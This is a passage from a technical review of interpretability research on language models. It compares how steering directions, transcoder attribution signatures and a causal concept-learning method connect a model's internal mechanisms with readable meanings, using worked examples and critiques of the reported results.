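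The first factor, which Shafran and Geva call capacity, measures how much the push changes the output. The second, responsiveness, is low when the concept's words are almost impossible or almost certain in the context. The third, alignment, measures whether the push favours those words over others.

Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, and each unit of push raises the score of the concept's token by 1 and lowers the other's by 1. If both tokens have a probability of 0.5, the three factors are 1, 0.5 and 1, and the concept's probability grows at a rate of 0.5 per unit of push. If the concept's token starts with a probability of 0.01, the factors are about 0.2, 0.1 and 1, and the rate is only about 0.02. The direction and its name are the same in both cases, but a researcher who tested only the second might conclude that the model doesn't use the direction.

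In measurements on 16,000 passages of web text, low capacity reduced the effect of steering with a difference of means by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make the vector suppress its own concept. A weak result on one set of prompts is therefore poor evidence that a readable direction has no causal role.

Capacity can also be used to select directions. Shafran and Geva found the 128 directions with the highest average capacity for each concept and layer, and trained a classifier that could use only those. Its median steering score was higher than an ordinary classifier's by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. There was a trade-off with detecting the concept, but it was small, as median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. However, the new classifiers often steered only about as well as the difference of means. All of these directions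 also came from labelled texts, so the experiment didn't test whether anyone could name an effective direction found without labels.

The autoencoder results are also weaker evidence for a conflict than they look. Before the selection step, more readable autoencoders tended to steer better, the opposite of a trade-off. Part of that link may be artificial, because a wrong description should lower both the interpretability score and the judge's rating of whether steered text contains the described concept. If the less readable autoencoders steered worse because more of their features did nothing, removing the features that do nothing would also remove the correlation. According to Wang and colleagues' outline of their analysis, the later comparison uses the improvement from selection, not the final steering score. Autoencoders that already steered well may have had less room to improve, which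 would lower the correlation.

Their interpretability score also doesn't measure semantic transparency, because it concerns when a feature is active, not what steering with it does. This omission can matter a lot. In Jørgensen and Hansen's reply to *AxBench*, better descriptions were associated with much better steering scores.

Searches by effect have also found vectors with obvious names, such as the hundreds that made a model write code.

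### Four answers and two ways to group them

*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on how meaning and mechanism are related. Cho, Roh and Kim sampled 500 different answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions. They represented each answer's meaning with an embedding from a separate language model, and its mechanism with an attribution signature, a list of estimates of how much each internal feature active on the question contributed to the answer.

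The features come from transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding its own input, it imitates what one of the model's multilayer perceptrons does, using a few active features at a time. If feature j has strength hⱼ, its attribution to the answer's token t is

Aⱼₜ = hⱼ × ∂ℓₜ/∂hⱼ

where ℓₜ is the token's score minus the average score over the whole vocabulary. The signature's entry for the feature is the average of Aⱼₜ over the answer's tokens. For example, suppose a feature has strength 2, and raising it by 1 would raise the score of the first answer token by 0.5 and that of the second by 0.1. Its attributions are 1 and 0.2, so its entry is 0.6. Each entry belongs to a particular feature, layer and token of the question.

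Cho and colleagues then grouped the answers to each question by minimising

H(C) + β_e D⁽ᵉ⁾ + β_a D⁽ᵃ⁾

The entropy H(C) = −Σ P_k log P_k, where P_k is group k's share of the total probability, penalizes having many groups. D⁽ᵉ⁾ is the average squared distance between an answer's meaning embedding and the mean of its group. D⁽ᵃ⁾ is the equivalent for signatures, but it sums the absolute differences from the group's median, which makes it less sensitive to extreme entries. More probable answers count for more in all three terms. The weights are β_e = γβ and β_a = (1 − γ)β, so β sets how fine the grouping is and γ sets the balance between meaning and mechanism.

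Suppose a model gives four equally likely answers to "Who won the World Cup?" Two answers say Brazil and two say Italy. For each country, one answer is just the name and the other adds a description of the team. One set of features produces the short answers and another produces the long ones. Let the meaning be 0 for Brazil and 1 for Italy, and the signature 0 for short answers and 1 for long ones. The last three columns show the total for different weights (β_e, β_a), using natural logarithms.

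| Grouping | H(C) | D⁽ᵉ⁾ | D⁽ᵃ⁾ | Total (2, 2) | Total (4, 1) | Total (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| By country | 0.69 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.69 | **1.19** | 2.69 |
| By length | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0 | **1.19** | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| All separate | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | **1.39** |

Grouping by country is perfect for meaning but no better for mechanism than one big group. Grouping by length does the reverse. Length gives the best grouping when meaning and mechanism each have a weight of 2, and country does when meaning has a weight of 4 and mechanism 1. Separating all four answers is best only when both weights are high. Each group is then consistent in both meaning and mechanism, but the grouping no longer summarises anything.

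### Meaning and mechanism in 150,000 answers

Cho and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in the real answers. Grouping them by meaning alone could produce groups that were well separated in meaning but poorly separated in mechanism, and grouping by mechanism alone could have the opposite problem.

One question was who sang "If god was one of us". At a coarse setting, the joint method formed three groups, which differed mainly in style. One contained solo artists with the song title in bold, one contained bands with a description of their members, and one had little formatting. The model named many different artists within each group. The best short name for a group was therefore often a style of answer, which someone reading for content could easily miss.

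The joint method had a lower mixed distortion, γD⁽ᵉ⁾ + (1 − γ)D⁽ᵃ⁾, than either single-view method in 94% of settings. The single-view methods used K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, with the number of groups chosen to give a similar entropy. The table shows the results for β = 1 and γ = 0.5.

| Clustering | H(C) | D⁽ᵉ⁾ | D⁽ᵃ⁾ | Mixed distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 1.87 | 0.18 | 9.15 | 4.66 |
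| Meaning only | 1.83 | 0.13 | 42.07 | 21.10 |
| Mechanism only | 1.83 | 0.18 | 29.48 | 14.83 |

We can learn little about meaning from the 94% figure. γ nominally gives signature and meaning equal weight, but signature distances are so much larger that meaning contributes only 0.09 of the joint method's 4.66.

The signature distances also don't look comparable between methods. At another setting, the joint method left almost all the answers in a single group, with a D⁽ᵃ⁾ of 18.85. K-means split the answers into several groups and had a much higher D⁽ᵃ⁾. Splitting answers into groups can't increase their average distance from their own group's median, so the two sets of figures must come from different calculations or different data. In a smaller test on Gemma 3 4B, K-means on mechanism alone beat the joint method in four of nine settings.

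The D⁽ᵉ⁾ column is more informative. With a single group, D⁽ᵉ⁾ was 0.26. Grouping by meaning reduced it to 0.13, and both other methods reduced it to 0.18, about 60% as large a reduction. Random groups of this size would hardly have reduced it at all. So grouping answers by mechanism recovers a good part of their meaning but not all of it. The loss is measurable, but much smaller than we would expect if meaning and mechanism were opposed.

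### Steering towards a group of answers

Cho and colleagues also tested whether the signatures identify features that affect the answers. For each group, they took the answer closest to its centre and picked the 5 or 10 features with the largest attributions. They strengthened or weakened those features while the model read the question, and measured how the scores of the tokens in the group's answers changed. At full strength, this either doubled a feature that supported the answer or switched that feature off.

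For the joint groups, the correlation between steering strength and the change in score ranged from 0.20 to 0.39, depending on the settings. Features from a random answer in the same group gave correlations of 0.10 to 0.23. For groups based on meaning alone, the correlation ranged from −0.13 to 0.05. A group of answers can therefore have a clear shared meaning without a shared set of features that moves the model towards that meaning.

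Suppressing features had a larger effect than strengthening them. With β = 1 and γ = 0.5, switching off the supporting features of a joint group lowered its score by 1.80, while doubling them raised it by only 0.63. Part of the joint method's advantage comes from its design, because it groups answers with similar attributions, and an attribution is already an estimate of how a feature affects an answer's scores. The test confirms that these estimates hold for larger changes, but it doesn't show that the model writes the group's answers more often.

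The results did not carry over well to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. On Qwen3-4B, the correlations were between 0.24 and 0.52, but a random answer from the group worked just as well as the central one. On Qwen3-8B, the model from the main experiment, the correlations were close to zero. Switching off the supporting features there raised the group's score by 4 to 5 points.

The study groups answers to one question at a time, and its features belong to particular words of that question. It doesn't produce a steering vector for other prompts, and its results can't be used to rank principal components, Jacobian vectors and autoencoder features by how well they combine effect and meaning. Cho and colleagues also didn't test names for the groups. They note that one group can mix the content of the answer with its format and how cautiously it is worded. Answers that are close together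 in an embedding may still be hard to describe in a phrase.

### Assuming that one concept separates two behaviours

A method could also try from the start to find directions that have both a strong causal basis and a clear meaning. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) does this by assuming that small changes in the right concepts are enough to change a model's behaviour.

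In Goyal and colleagues' main example, a model predicts from a short biography whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually outputs "yes" for lawyers and "no" for painters. For accountants and others with medium incomes, it outputs "yes" more often for men than for women. The probability of "yes" therefore falls into four ranges, which they treat as four classes of behaviour. Changing only the gender can move the output between the two middle classes, and changing only the occupation can move it from the top class to a middle one.

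They assume that for every concept, there is some pair of classes where only that concept has to change to get from one class to the other. They also assume that the concepts z determine the probability of each class through weighted sums, p(c | z) ∝ exp(w_c · z). Nobody has to label or name the concepts, but someone has to define the classes or get them by clustering the model's output probabilities.

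The method trains a small network to turn the model's final activation into a short list of numbers, ẑ, with one entry per concept. Training has two goals. One is to predict the class from ẑ, using weighted sums as in the assumption. The other is to make

minᵢⱼ ‖ẑⱼ − ẑᵢ − δ̂ₖₗ‖²

small for each pair of classes k and l, where i is an example from class k and j an example from class l. The vector δ̂ₖₗ is learned too, but it can have only one nonzero entry. Only the closest-fitting pair counts, because most pairs of biographies differ in more than one concept. Across all the pairs of classes, the vectors δ̂ₖₗ must between them use every entry of ẑ.

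Suppose two biographies differ only in occupation, and a correct ẑ represents the difference as (1, 0). A δ̂ with one nonzero entry can fit this exactly. If ẑ mixes occupation and gender, the difference might be (0.71, 0.71). The best δ̂ with one nonzero entry is then (0.71, 0) or (0, 0.71), and either leaves a squared error of about 0.5.

Goyal and colleagues prove that if the classes are predicted perfectly and there are more classes than concepts, the concepts are determined up to an invertible linear map plus a constant. If the assumption about single changes also holds and training meets both goals, only the order and scale of the concepts remain undetermined. Joshi and colleagues' proof for sparse shift autoencoders has a similar structure but uses differences between texts instead of differences between behaviours.

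They tested this on artificial data with two or three known concepts, scrambled by three kinds of function. The table shows how strongly the learned numbers correlated with the true concepts, where 1 is perfect recovery. The first method learns only to reconstruct the data, and the second also learns to predict the classes.

| Concepts and scrambling | Reconstruction | With class prediction | Full method |
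|---|---|---|---|
| Two, linear | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Two, nonlinear, sparse | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Two, nonlinear, not sparse | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Three, linear | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Three, nonlinear, sparse | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Three, nonlinear, not sparse | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

All three methods kept nearly all the information about the concepts. The simpler ones failed because they mixed the concepts together, which makes a direction hard to name. In the hardest case, the full method was only slightly better than class prediction.

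In a more realistic test, Goyal and colleagues used activations from real biographies and simulated the model's answers from gender and occupation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation with the true concepts was 0.81 for the full method, 0.54 with class prediction alone and 0.51 for two features from a sparse autoencoder. The full method had an advantage over the autoencoder, whose training didn't use the classes. Goyal and colleagues also chose the size of their network by how well it separated the known concepts on validation data, which isn't possible when the concepts are unknown.

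Because a formula produced the simulated answers, the experiment shows that the method can recover known concepts from activations, but not that those concepts cause the model's own behaviour. In a case study of real refusals, Goyal and colleagues interpreted the two learned dimensions as harmfulness and topic, but had no known concepts to check this interpretation against.

They leave steering a model with the results to future work. This may not be straightforward, because the network that produces ẑ is nonlinear, so changing one entry of ẑ need not correspond to adding a fixed vector to the activation. They also acknowledge that the assumption about single changes is hard to verify. If two concepts always have to change together to alter a behaviour, the method still returns the requested number of dimensions, and a blend of the two could look like a single concept.
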